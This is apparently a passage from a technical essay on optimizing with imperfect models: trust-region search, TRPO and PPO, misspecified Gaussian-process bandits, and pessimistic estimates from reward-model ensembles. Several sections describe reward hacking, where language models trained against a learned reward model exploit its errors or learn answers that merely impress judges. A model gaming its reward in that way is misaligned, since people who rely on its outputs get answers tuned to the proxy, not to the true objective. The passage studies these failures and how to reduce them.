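A model can still be poor inside a small box. Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, examine the model's *lengthscale*, roughly the distance over which true values are assumed to stay similar. In a box with D variables and sides of length L, the typical distance between two random points is proportional to L√D. With 100 variables and sides of 0.8, it is about 3. If the lengthscale is 0.5, almost all the points are then unrelated under the model, so testing one option gives very little information about any other. With sides of 0.1, the typical distance is only about 0.4, and the same lengthscale can make the model too smooth to follow local bumps.

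Tang and Paulson make the expected lengthscale proportional to L√D, so it changes with the box. In ten runs of each problem, their version found better options than TuRBO on test functions with 50 and 100 variables and on a route-planning problem with 60.

Another successor keeps all its past results, whereas TuRBO discards those from abandoned boxes. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) reports that this method beat TuRBO on functions with 10 to 100 variables. Both did far better than similar methods that searched the whole space at once.

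### Trust regions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the agent searches over *policies*, rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. U is a policy's expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Measuring U for a new policy means running that policy many times, so programs use data from the old policy to estimate U for a slightly different one.

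In 2015 Schulman, Levine and colleagues, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced a method now known as TRPO. Its surrogate judges the new policy's actions in the situations that the old policy used to reach. It ignores the fact that different actions lead to different situations, which was the problem with the insulin program. But at the old policy it has the same value and slope as U, as Alexandrov and colleagues require, and the size of the error is limited:

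U(new) ≥ Û(new) − C × KL.

KL is the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. The constant is C = 4aγ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor and a is the largest amount by which any action is better or worse than the old policy's average. If an agent knows exactly how good each action is, maximizing the right-hand side never makes its policy worse.

This guarantee allows only tiny policy updates. If each time step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, then γ is 0.99 and C is 39,600a. A KL divergence of 0.01 would then carry a penalty of 396a, but the surrogate's predicted gain can never exceed 100a. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence to a chosen value. This gives up the guarantee, although Schulman and colleagues found that the policy still tended to improve steadily.

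TRPO also checks each step before taking it, and shortens the step if the check fails. According to a documentation page also titled *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a step passes if it stays within the KL limit and improves the surrogate. In Alexandrov and colleagues' algorithm, the agent would check whether U improved.

The more popular successor, PPO, is simpler. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If an action turned out better than average, the surrogate increases until the action is 20% more likely, then stays flat, which removes the incentive for large changes. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. The negative average is due to one task on which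 the unlimited version did terribly.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO limits policy changes only approximately, because it uses a noisy estimate from a single sampled action instead of the true difference between the old and new policies. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) replaced PPO's limit with an exact KL limit on each word or word fragment that a language model writes. Training became faster and more stable, and the models solved more mathematics and programming problems.

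TRPO and PPO keep the limited step but drop the rule for accepting or rejecting it. If an update makes the policy worse, the next round starts from the worse policy. For protection, they rely instead on a form of refitting, in which each round collects new rewards from the current policy. In a simulated robot task, those rewards are the true objective. They are nearly the true objective when a program can verify a language model's answers. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the TRPO bound for that setting.

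### When the reward is also an estimate

Developers often train language models on scores from a reward model, which is itself an estimate of the true objective. The surrogate may mispredict the reward model's scores, and the reward model may misjudge the answers. Small steps and fresh scores limit the first error but don't affect the second. Even if the developer restored the full trust-region test, it would not detect the second error, because r would compare a predicted reward-model score with an actual one.

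Suppose the true objective is still −x², but the agent has to use a learned reward of −(x + 1)², which peaks at −1 instead of 0. It starts at x = 2 with a radius of 2 and follows the trust-region algorithm exactly.

| Point tested | Predicted gain in reward | Actual gain in reward | r | Decision | True value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | Accept | 0 |
| −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Reject | 0 |
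| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Accept | −1 |

The agent reaches the true optimum on its first step and then leaves it. The last step passes the test with r = 0.5 but lowers the true value. Gao and colleagues measured this kind of decline in language models.

Small steps don't prevent this, because the trust region moves with the policy. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so a hundred updates in the same direction, each with a divergence of 0.02, can add up to a divergence of 200 instead of 2. To limit the total distance, developers often add a fixed penalty for moving away from the original model.

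To reduce the second gap, developers have to go back to human judgements. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They collected new judgements on the current model's answers, refitted the reward model and trained again. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold model stood in for the human judges. It had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions.

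Refitting helped a great deal. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high divergences for every method Wolf and colleagues tried for combining the data, as long as each round started from the original model. Refitting on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

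The starting point of each round also mattered. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, refitting the reward model often failed to repair the damage from exploiting the old one, and the policy's average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round from the original model was the most reliable choice. This undoes bad steps, as the trust-region algorithm does, but also discards good ones.

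A developer could instead add the missing acceptance test by asking people to compare answers from the old and new policies, and keeping the new policy only if they prefer its answers. This takes many judgements when the improvement is small. If people prefer the new policy's answers 52% of the time, the developer needs about 2,500 comparisons to put the result two standard errors from a tie. The test would catch any decline that the judges can recognize, but would miss cases where the answers have become better only at impressing them.

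## Bayesian optimization when the model of the objective is wrong

Unlike trust regions, which keep a search near options that the agent has already tested, *Bayesian optimization* searches the whole space. The agent chooses each test partly by how uncertain its estimates are. Those estimates usually come from a Gaussian process, which TuRBO also fits inside its trust regions. If the model's standard deviations are about right, theorems limit how much the agent can lose. But the standard deviations depend on assumptions about the objective, and if those assumptions are wrong, the agent may never test the best option.

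### Choosing the next test

Before any tests, the model gives every option the same mean and standard deviation. It also has a *kernel*, a formula for the correlation between the values of any two options, which usually falls with the distance between them. Suppose the mean starts at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, and the agent tests one option without noise and gets the result y. For another option whose correlation with the first is ρ, the model now gives

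mean = ρy, standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²).

If y is 2, a close neighbour with a correlation of 0.8 gets a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A distant option with a correlation of 0.1 gets a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.995, so the agent has learned almost nothing about it. After more tests, the formulas use a matrix of correlations, but the principle is the same. The agent picks an option by some rule, evaluates U there, updates the model and repeats.

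Jones and colleagues use a rule called *expected improvement*. Let m be an option's mean, s its standard deviation, and "best" the highest true value found so far. A test improves on the best value only if its result is higher, and the average size of that improvement, counting failures as zero, is

EI = (m − best) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), where z = (m − best)/s.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The agent tests the option with the highest EI, and can stop when no option has an EI high enough to justify another test.

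The other common choice is the *upper-confidence rule*, which selects the option with the highest

m + βs,

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. For example, suppose the best value so far is 10 and β is 2.

| Option | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Upper confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10.3 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 0.40 | 13 |
| C | 8 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 9 |

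Both rules select B, although its predicted value is below the best result so far. A will almost certainly bring little or no gain, while B could have a value of 12.

Jones and colleagues show how expected improvement moves a search away from a local optimum. After five tests of a function of one variable, expected improvement was highest at 2.8, near a local optimum, so the agent tested there. That test removed most of the uncertainty in the area, and expected improvement was then highest at 8.8, in a region with few tests. An agent that always tested the point with the highest predicted mean would have stayed near 2.8.

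### Why testing overestimated options can help

The upper-confidence rule favours options whose value the agent may be greatly overestimating. As with refitting, this does no lasting harm, because the agent tests the option before committing to it.

Suppose no option's true value is higher than its score, m + βs. If the option with the highest score, c, is one that the agent has already tested without noise, its standard deviation is zero and its score is its true value. With b again the truly best option,

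U(c) = score(c) ≥ score(b) ≥ U(b),

so c is at least as good as b. When the agent only refitted its surrogate, it could still lose the amount by which it underestimated b. The upper-confidence rule prevents this loss by never underestimating any option.

The tests before that point may be poor, but there is a limit on how poor. If the true values also never fall below m − βs, then

U(b) ≤ m(b) + βs(b) ≤ m(c) + βs(c) ≤ U(c) + 2βs(c).

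The tested option therefore falls short of the best option by at most 2β times the standard deviation at the tested option. A very bad result is possible only where the agent was very uncertain, and the test reduces that uncertainty.

How much regret accumulates over T tests, or *rounds*, depends on how much the agent can learn about one option by testing others. The usual measure is the *maximum information gain*, γ. For the most informative set of T tests, it is

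γ = ½ × Σ log(1 + s²/λ),

where s is the standard deviation at each option just before its test and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. If all options are unrelated, every new one adds the same amount and γ grows in proportion to T. If U is a weighted sum of d variables, γ grows only like d log T, because a few tests reveal most of the weights. The standard deviations at the T tested options add up to at most √((2λ + 1)γT), and multiplying this by 2β gives a limit on the total regret.

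*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) proved the first bounds of this kind in which the average regret per round tends to zero for common kernels. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020), the total regret over T rounds is of order √(γT) if U is a random draw from the model. For the upper-confidence rule, the bound is of order γ√T if U is any fixed function of limited complexity. With γ = 100 and T = 10,000, these are 0.1 and 1 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms.

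All this assumes that a bad test does little harm, as in a crash simulation. Testing an optimistic catch limit could be disastrous for a fishery, so a cautious manager would subtract the uncertainty from the estimate instead of adding it.

### When the stated uncertainty is too small

The argument for the upper-confidence rule fails if the best option's true value is above its score. The agent then has no reason to test that option, so it never finds the mistake.

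Jones shows this with a function whose first few test results happen to look smooth and almost quadratic. The kernel's settings come from those results, so the model gives very small standard deviations. The agent always tests the option with the highest mean plus five standard deviations. If the model were correct, a given value would exceed that bound less than once in three million cases. After two more tests the function turns out to be less smooth, and the standard deviations grow. But between the first two points, where the true optimum lies, the bound is still below the best value found, so the search never returns there.

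Expected improvement finds the optimum of this function, but only after an almost exhaustive search around the best early point. It would also fail on Jones's most extreme example, in which U is a sine wave and the agent happens to test it only at the bottom of its troughs. Every result is −1, so the fitted model is a flat line with a standard deviation of zero. Expected improvement is then zero everywhere, and an agent that uses it as a stopping rule will stop at the worst possible value.

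Jones attributes these failures to working in two stages, where the agent first estimates the model's settings from the results and then treats those estimates as correct. Instead, the agent can assume that an untested option reaches a target value and choose the settings that make this assumption most plausible given the results. It repeats this for many options and tests the most plausible one. For the sine wave, the agent would then consider curves that rise between the troughs, which the two-stage method rules out. On the function where the upper-confidence rule failed, this method with a range of targets needed 15 evaluations to get near the optimum. A two-stage method that aimed for several sizes of improvement at once needed only 10, but would still fail on the sine wave.

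An agent can also check the standard deviations before relying on them. Jones and colleagues leave out one test result at a time, predict it from the others, and see whether it lies within three standard deviations of the prediction. When they fitted a model to 21 values of a standard test function, one result was about four standard deviations off and the other errors showed a pattern. When they modelled the logarithm of the function instead, every result was within three standard deviations. The new predictions were still not very accurate, but the standard deviations correctly reflected the size of the errors. This check is worth doing, though it can't reveal features that none of the tests touched. In the sine example, the agent's model would pass the check because it would predict every omitted trough perfectly.

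### Fitted settings that never recover

Bull (2011) proves in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* that more tests may not correct a bad start. If the kernel has finite smoothness and its settings stay fixed, expected improvement approaches the optimum of every function in the class that the kernel defines. But if the agent re-estimates the settings by maximum likelihood, as practitioners usually do, there are smooth functions in the same class on which expected improvement almost certainly never comes within some fixed distance of the optimum.

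The problem is the model's overall scale σ, which is roughly the standard deviation it gives to options far from any test. With n tests, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

σ² = R²/n,

where R² measures how complicated a curve has to be to pass through all the results. If U were a random draw from the model, R² would grow in proportion to n and the estimate would settle at the right level. But for any fixed function in the class, R² can't exceed a certain limit. The estimate of σ therefore shrinks towards zero as the tests accumulate, even if most of them are in one small area.

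Suppose the model predicts that an untested region is 1 point below the best value, with a standard deviation of 1 after 10 tests. The expected improvement there is 0.08. After 1,000 tests elsewhere, with R² unchanged, the standard deviation is 0.1. The region is now ten standard deviations below the best value, and its expected improvement is less than 10⁻²⁵. Even a negligible expected gain near the current best point exceeds that, although the agent has learned nothing new about the region.

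Bull sets σ² equal to R² without dividing by n, which restores convergence at the same rate as with fixed settings. A simpler protection is to choose a small share of the tests at random, perhaps one in ten or one in a hundred. This works even with the usual estimate of σ and nearly achieves the best possible worst-case rate. That rate can be very slow. For a fairly rough function of ten variables, halving the remaining loss can take about a thousand times as many tests.

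Bull notes that the functions in the proof are reasonable to optimize but constant over some intervals, a property that has probability zero under the Gaussian process. An agent that trusted its model completely would rule them out in advance.

Even with fixed settings, the search can fail if the kernel assumes too much smoothness. *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (Yarotsky, 2011) includes an example with the popular Gaussian kernel, e^(−(x − y)²). The objective was e^(−x²) between −1 and 1, and the first test was at its peak, x = 0. The next five tests were at −0.63, 0.77, 0.23, −0.1 and 0.0036, and the tenth was within 10⁻⁴³ of 0, so the search had effectively stopped exploring.

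In this case the agent already had the best option. But the objective could have a smooth, taller bump in a region that the search never visits, and the agent would miss it because every test result would be the same. Functions that match this kernel are so smooth that their values in one small area determine them everywhere. The model's standard deviations therefore shrink towards zero even far from the tests. Yarotsky recommends a rougher kernel, such as one from the *Matérn* family, whose smoothness the user can set. Yarotsky also points out that many real projects have too few tests for this long-run behaviour to matter, and that occasional tests spread over the whole space would restore convergence.

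### Defining the misfit

These examples show that a wrong model can fail, but not how the loss depends on how wrong it is. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, measure the error by its largest size. The model's assumed class contains every function whose complexity is at most some limit B, where the kernel determines how complexity is measured. The model is *misspecified* if U is not in the class. Its misspecification is the smallest ε for which some function f in the class satisfies

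|f(x) − U(x)| ≤ ε for every option x.

The misfit may come from a wrong kernel, assuming too much smoothness, or badly estimated settings. With many common kernels, allowing a larger B can make ε arbitrarily small for any continuous objective. But a larger B requires a larger β, and therefore more exploration.

If the agent knew f, it could choose f's highest point and lose at most 2ε, by the uniform error bound. But it has to learn f from tests of U, and the standard confidence intervals don't account for the difference between f and U. As tests accumulate, the standard deviations approach zero but the misfit remains, so the intervals eventually become too narrow to contain the function they are supposed to.

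### Widening the intervals

The first of Bogunovic and Krause's algorithms, EC-GP-UCB, uses the upper-confidence rule with enlarged intervals. In round t it tests the option with the highest

m + (β + ε√(t/λ)) × s.

β includes the extra term because each of the t results may differ from f by up to ε. In the worst case these differences all push the mean in the same direction, and Bogunovic and Krause prove that together they move it by at most ε√(t/λ) standard deviations. With ε = 0.01, λ = 1 and t = 10,000, the term adds 1 to β.

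The extra term grows with t, but the standard deviations shrink. If the agent has tested an option 10,000 times, the option's standard deviation is about 0.01, so the enlargement adds only ε = 0.01 to its score. An option that the agent has hardly tested, with a standard deviation of 0.5, gets an extra 0.5. The agent therefore keeps exploring such options longer than it would with the ordinary rule.

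The total regret over T rounds is then at most of order

B√(γT) + γ√T + εT√γ.

The first two terms are the usual regret from learning the objective. If γ grows slowly enough, they become negligible per round as T increases. The third term comes from the misfit and adds ε√γ in every round, which does not shrink as T increases.

Part of this extra regret is unavoidable. Suppose there are infinitely many options, and U is 0 at all of them except one, where it is ε. The function that is 0 everywhere is in the class and within ε of U. Any search will keep getting results of 0, which don't indicate where the exception is, and will lose ε in each round. So every algorithm's worst-case total regret is at least proportional to εT. It is not known whether the factor √γ is also necessary.

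### Searching without knowing the misfit

EC-GP-UCB needs a value for ε, which an agent rarely knows. If the agent leaves out the enlargement, the misfit may make the best option's score too low. The agent then rarely tests near that option, so the standard deviation there stays high and the standard proof no longer bounds the loss.

*Phased uncertainty sampling*, the second algorithm in the paper, avoids this by separating exploration from judgement. It works in phases of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more tests:

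1. Forget all earlier results, but keep the list of options still under consideration.
2. In each test of the phase, pick the option on the list with the highest standard deviation, however good or bad it looks.
3. At the end of the phase, fit the model to the new results and compute m + βs and m − βs for every option on the list.
4. Remove every option whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, and start a phase twice as long.

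For example, if the best-looking option has bounds of 4 and 6, the agent removes an option with bounds of 2.5 and 3.5 but keeps one with bounds of 1 and 5.

The intervals are the ordinary ones, so they may be too narrow, and the agent may remove the best option. But it can't remove every good one. After m tests of the most uncertain options, no remaining option has a standard deviation above √((1 + 2λ)γ/m). The misfit can shift a mean by at most ε√(m/λ) standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives

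ε√((2 + 1/λ)γ),

in which m has cancelled out. Judged by f, the list therefore always keeps an option that is at most twice this much worse than the best one it had at the start of the phase. With ε = 0.01, λ = 1 and γ = 100, that is 0.35. Such losses can add up over phases, but 10,000 tests take only 14 phases. Up to logarithmic factors, the total regret has the same bound as for EC-GP-UCB.

The algorithm doesn't need ε, but the size of its guarantee depends on ε, so an agent that doesn't know ε can't tell how much it may be losing. The agent also has to supply B, and Bull points out that no estimate of a function's complexity can always be right, since the function may have a spike where nobody has tested.

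Eliminating options also requires the list of options to stay the same. If the options change every round, Bogunovic and Krause instead run several copies of EC-GP-UCB, each with a different guess for ε, and drop a copy when its rewards fall too far below what its guess implies. When each round's set of options is drawn at random from the same distribution, this achieves almost the same bound as when ε is known.

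### How a small misfit becomes a large error

The factor √γ comes from the way a fitted model combines its results. Suppose U is within ε of a straight line, and an agent tests it at 0 and 1 and extends the line through the results to 2. Its prediction is

2 × U(1) − U(0).

If U is ε above the true line at 1 and ε below it at 0, the prediction at 2 is 3ε above the line. If U is also ε below the line at 2, the agent overestimates U there by 4ε. Repeating the tests at 0 and 1 wouldn't help, but testing at 0 and 2 would, because every prediction between those points is then an average of the two results, and averaging can't enlarge the misfit.

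With many variables, even the best placement of tests may not prevent this. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied agents that predict future reward as a weighted sum of d known features. They proved that an agent can need exponentially many trials even when some choice of weights predicts that reward everywhere to within a small error. This holds even if the agent knows exactly how its actions change the situation and only has to learn the rewards.

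*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) turns the argument into a simpler problem with a single choice. Suppose there are a million options, each described by a vector of about 11,000 features. That is enough features to give every option a vector of length 1 that is almost perpendicular to all the others, with an overlap of at most 0.1. One secret option is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. If the agent used the secret option's features as its weights, it would predict exactly 1 for that option and between −0.1 and 0.1 for the others, so a model with a misfit of only 0.1 exists. But the agent can't identify those weights without finding the secret option, which takes about 500,000 tests on average. If it stops early, it will probably lose 1, ten times the misfit.

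Lattimore and colleagues also show that an agent can do much better if it accepts a somewhat larger loss. With about 4d log log d well-chosen tests, it can always find an option whose regret is at most about

2ε(1 + √(2d)).

For 50 features and a misfit of 0.01, this takes about 290 tests, however many options there are, and the regret is at most about 0.22. An agent that already knew the best weights would have a regret of at most 0.02, so having to learn them makes the bound 11 times larger. Getting the regret close to the misfit can take a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of features.

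The amplification appears when an agent searches for the highest prediction, but not in the usual test of a learned model, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In that test, the average squared error after n examples is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the misfit term ε².

*Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) objects that the hard examples rely on features that carry little information, and that learning is efficient if the model is accurate enough. Du and colleagues maintain that their examples are not unusual, since almost any set of features allows a hard example. Both positions can hold, because the outcome depends on the size of ε√d. In the example with a million options, ε√d is about 10, far more than the range of true values, so the guarantee is useless. With the same number of features and a misfit of 0.001, the regret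 would be at most 0.3, and an agent could be sure of finding an option worth 1 among options worth 0 with about 99,000 tests.

For Gaussian processes, γ takes the place of the number of features, d. With a linear kernel, γ is of order d log T, so Bogunovic and Krause's penalty of ε√γ per round becomes ε√d, up to logarithms. The √γ factor therefore can't be removed in general.

### Fitting locally

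Maran and Szepesvári (2026) show in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* that it can be removed, or greatly reduced, for many kernels. They use the fact that a misfit does less damage when each prediction depends mainly on nearby results.

The first setting is offline. The agent receives results for randomly drawn options, fits a model and chooses the option with the highest prediction. The effect of the misfit depends on the *Lebesgue constant*, Λ, which is the largest factor by which the fitting procedure can increase a function's largest absolute value. In the straight-line example, the prediction at 2 gave the two results weights of 2 and −1. The absolute values of these weights add up to 3, so a misfit of ε could move the prediction by 3ε. In general, with enough data, the misfit contributes at most about (Λ + 1)ε to the error of a prediction. For the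 straight line, where Λ is 3, this is 4ε, as before.

Earlier proofs amount to the general limit Λ ≤ √D, where D is the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can fit. Maran and Szepesvári prove a much smaller limit for some kernels with one variable. Their theorem treats the kernel as a sum of patterns, such as waves of increasing frequency, each with its own weight. If the patterns behave like waves in a certain technical sense and the weights never increase with frequency, Λ is at most of order

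log(e + κ/τ).

Here κ is a limit on the size of the kernel and τ is the amount of smoothing in the fit. Agents with more data usually smooth less. If the weights fall with the square of the frequency, reducing τ by a factor of 10,000 multiplies √D by about 10 but adds only about 9 to the logarithm.

Standard kernels don't automatically meet the condition on the patterns, but a user can make them meet it by repeating the kernel periodically at long intervals. This hardly changes the kernel within the region of interest if correlations fade with distance. The result doesn't extend to every kernel, however. Maran and Szepesvári construct some for which Λ is about as large as √D and no reasonable change of weights fixes this.

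With m variables, the logarithm is raised to the power 2m − 1. In theory this still grows slowly, but it can be very large. With κ = 1, τ = 0.0001 and five variables, the logarithm is 9.2 and its ninth power is about 470 million, while the old limit, √D, would be at most 100. The new limit is therefore an improvement mainly for one or two variables, or when the smoothing is extremely light.

The online result, where the agent chooses its own tests, doesn't have this problem. The agent begins with one model for the whole space. When a region contains enough tests, the agent splits it in half along every variable and fits a separate model to each part. Smaller regions need more tests before they split. For one Matérn kernel, a square with sides of 1/8 splits into four squares after 64 tests. In every round, the agent applies the upper-confidence rule across all the regions. It enlarges the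 confidence intervals as EC-GP-UCB does, but counts only the tests within the region instead of all t tests. A misfit in one region can't distort the predictions in another, and the enlargement stays small.

The total regret is of order √(γT) + εT, up to logarithms, so the misfit term no longer has the factor √γ. No algorithm can avoid the εT that remains. The proof requires the kernel's weights to fall quickly enough, and to become smaller when the kernel is restricted to a smaller region. It also requires the kernel's patterns to stay within a fixed height in every region. Matérn kernels meet both requirements. The old penalty could be worst for these kernels, because γ is nearly proportional to T when there are many variables and the objective is rough. However, the agent again has to know ε, as well as B.

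With an information gain of 100 and ε = 0.01, the penalties are as follows, constants and logarithms aside.

| Method | Does the agent need to know ε? | Misfit penalty per round | Over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC-GP-UCB | Yes | ε√γ = 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Phased uncertainty sampling | No | ε√γ = 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Splitting the domain | Yes | ε = 0.01 | 100 |

After 10,000 rounds, the ordinary loss from learning is still larger than these penalties, at about γ/√T = 1 per round for the first two methods and √(γ/T) = 0.1 for the third. If γ stayed at 100, the loss from misfit would become the larger one only after about a million rounds with any of the methods. Engineers who can run only a few hundred crash simulations will never get that far. The greater risk for them is that a few misleading early results can make the model's standard deviations much too small from the start.

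## Choosing without a test: pessimistic estimates and limited search

While the crash engineers still have simulations left, they lose little by testing a design they may be overestimating. Once the simulations run out, they will build the next design they choose. An agent in that position has reason to subtract its uncertainty from its estimates, instead of adding it as the upper-confidence rule does.

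In the earlier example, the best tested option was worth exactly 10 and there were three untested ones. With β = 2, the pessimistic estimates are 10.1 − 0.2 = 9.9 for A, 9 − 4 = 5 for B and 8 − 1 = 7 for C. All three are below 10, so an agent with no tests left would keep the tested option, though it would try B if it could run another test.

### The guarantee

Suppose the agent knows a limit w(x) on the error at each option, so that |error(x)| ≤ w(x), and chooses the option c with the highest Û − w. This score is a *lower confidence bound*, and choosing by it is called *pessimism*. For every option x,

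U(c) ≥ Û(c) − w(c) ≥ Û(x) − w(x) ≥ U(x) − 2w(x).

The proof follows the same steps as the one for the uniform error bound. Setting x to b, the truly best option, shows that the agent loses at most 2w(b).

If the agent instead picks the highest Û, the same reasoning gives only

U(c) ≥ Û(c) − w(c) ≥ Û(b) − w(c) ≥ U(b) − w(b) − w(c).

The loss now depends on the uncertainty at the chosen option. Large overestimates are possible only where w is large, so a search for the highest estimate tends to end at such an option. A pessimistic agent's loss is limited by its uncertainty about the best option, which doesn't grow as the agent searches further. If w is the same everywhere, the two rules choose the same option and both lose at most 2w.

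### When w is too small

The pessimistic score can be rewritten as

Û(x) − w(x) = U(x) + (error(x) − w(x)).

So the agent is still maximizing an estimate, but the estimate's error is now error − w. If w is large enough, no option is overestimated. If w is too small for some options, they remain overestimated and a search can find them.

In the earlier case, ten well-studied options are worth 1, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and many poorly studied options are worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1. If w is k standard deviations, the chance that the agent picks a worthless option is roughly as follows.

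| k | 1,000 worthless options | 1,000,000 worthless options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | 6% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 5 | almost 0 | 1% |

A penalty that works for a short search can fail for a long one. The necessary k rises slowly when errors are normal, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options, and much faster when errors are heavy-tailed.

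### Disagreement between models

Learned estimates don't come with a reliable w. To get a substitute, developers usually train an *ensemble* of several models on the same task, with different random starting points or different samples of the data. The models' predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are sparse, so the size of the differences can serve as w.

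*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine the scores: take their average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Suppose three reward models give one answer 8, 7 and 3, and another answer 6, 6 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6 against 5.7. The second ranks higher if the agent takes the lowest score, 5 against 3, or subtracts half the variance from the average, 5.6 against 3.7.

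In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested these rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment, including runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. The two pessimistic rules almost eliminated the decline in best-of-n sampling. They reduced it in reinforcement learning, where adding a small KL penalty removed the rest.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some reward hacking remained, because all the members made similar errors.

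Adding members to an ensemble doesn't remove the error that all its models share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half from a shared part and half from a part independent of the other models. The average of five models has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6, and a thousand models would reduce it only to about 0.5. Disagreement among the models doesn't measure the shared half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that is best according to the biased average.

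Disagreement among an ensemble's members may be a poor guide even to the errors they don't share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving that choosing new training examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

*RewardUQ* (2026) lists several alternatives to ensembles. One treats the fitted parameters of a single model as uncertain and calculates how much its scores would vary as a result. Another trains the model to predict a variance along with each score. That variance reflects noise in the human judgements, which is different from uncertainty caused by too little data. If people disagree about jokes, the variance for jokes will be high however many judgements the developers collect.

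### Penalizing unusual answers

Yu and colleagues compute w from a single reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers, and w is the network's squared error, which is large for unusual answers. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

With 512 answers per problem, the percentages of correct choices were:

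| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combined score also beat 79.3%, the reward model's best result with any number of answers. On the two harder tests, the penalty prevented much of the damage from using the reward model, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best.

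For one GSM8K problem, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th place to first. Part of the benefit may therefore come from recognizing the expected format, which wouldn't help against wrong answers that follow the format.

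Yu and colleagues also tried penalties that were too small. When w had a fifth of the weight, GSM8K accuracy at 512 answers was 72.5%, compared with 81.0% when it had four fifths. A larger network reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately but reached only 78% to 80%, while the smaller ones reached 81% or 82%. They attribute this to the larger network also learning to reproduce unusual answers, which made w too small for the answers it was meant to penalize.

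### Building pessimism into the estimate

Developers can also train the estimate to be pessimistic. Trabucco and colleagues did this for fixed sets of past designs with a method called *conservative objective models*. During training, a program repeatedly searches for designs that the network rates highly. The developers then adjust the network to lower the scores of those designs and raise the scores of designs in the data, while still fitting the known results. This reduces the overestimates that a search is likely to find, but it also lowers the scores of new designs that are good. A longer search than the one used in training may still find overestimates.

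A similar idea is common in *offline reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed record of past decisions and can't try anything new. Many offline methods estimate the value of an action from its immediate reward plus the highest estimated value available at the next step, so the optimizer's curse applies at every step. Suppose each situation offers ten equally good actions, and each estimate gets a new, independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 1.5 too high on average. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the overestimates add up to about 14. An offline agent can't discover this error by trying the actions.

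*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes two standard remedies. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data, and implicit Q-learning never uses estimates for such actions. In 2021 Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang proved that a pessimistic offline agent loses at most twice its total uncertainty about the steps the best policy would take. This is the 2w(b) result summed over a sequence of decisions.

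Pessimism in offline training doesn't necessarily prevent a model from exploiting its reward model later. *Pessimism's Paradox* reports that language models kept closer to their original behaviour during offline training exploited their reward model more when training continued online. The developers had relied on caution in offline training to make the online stage safer.

### Quantilizers

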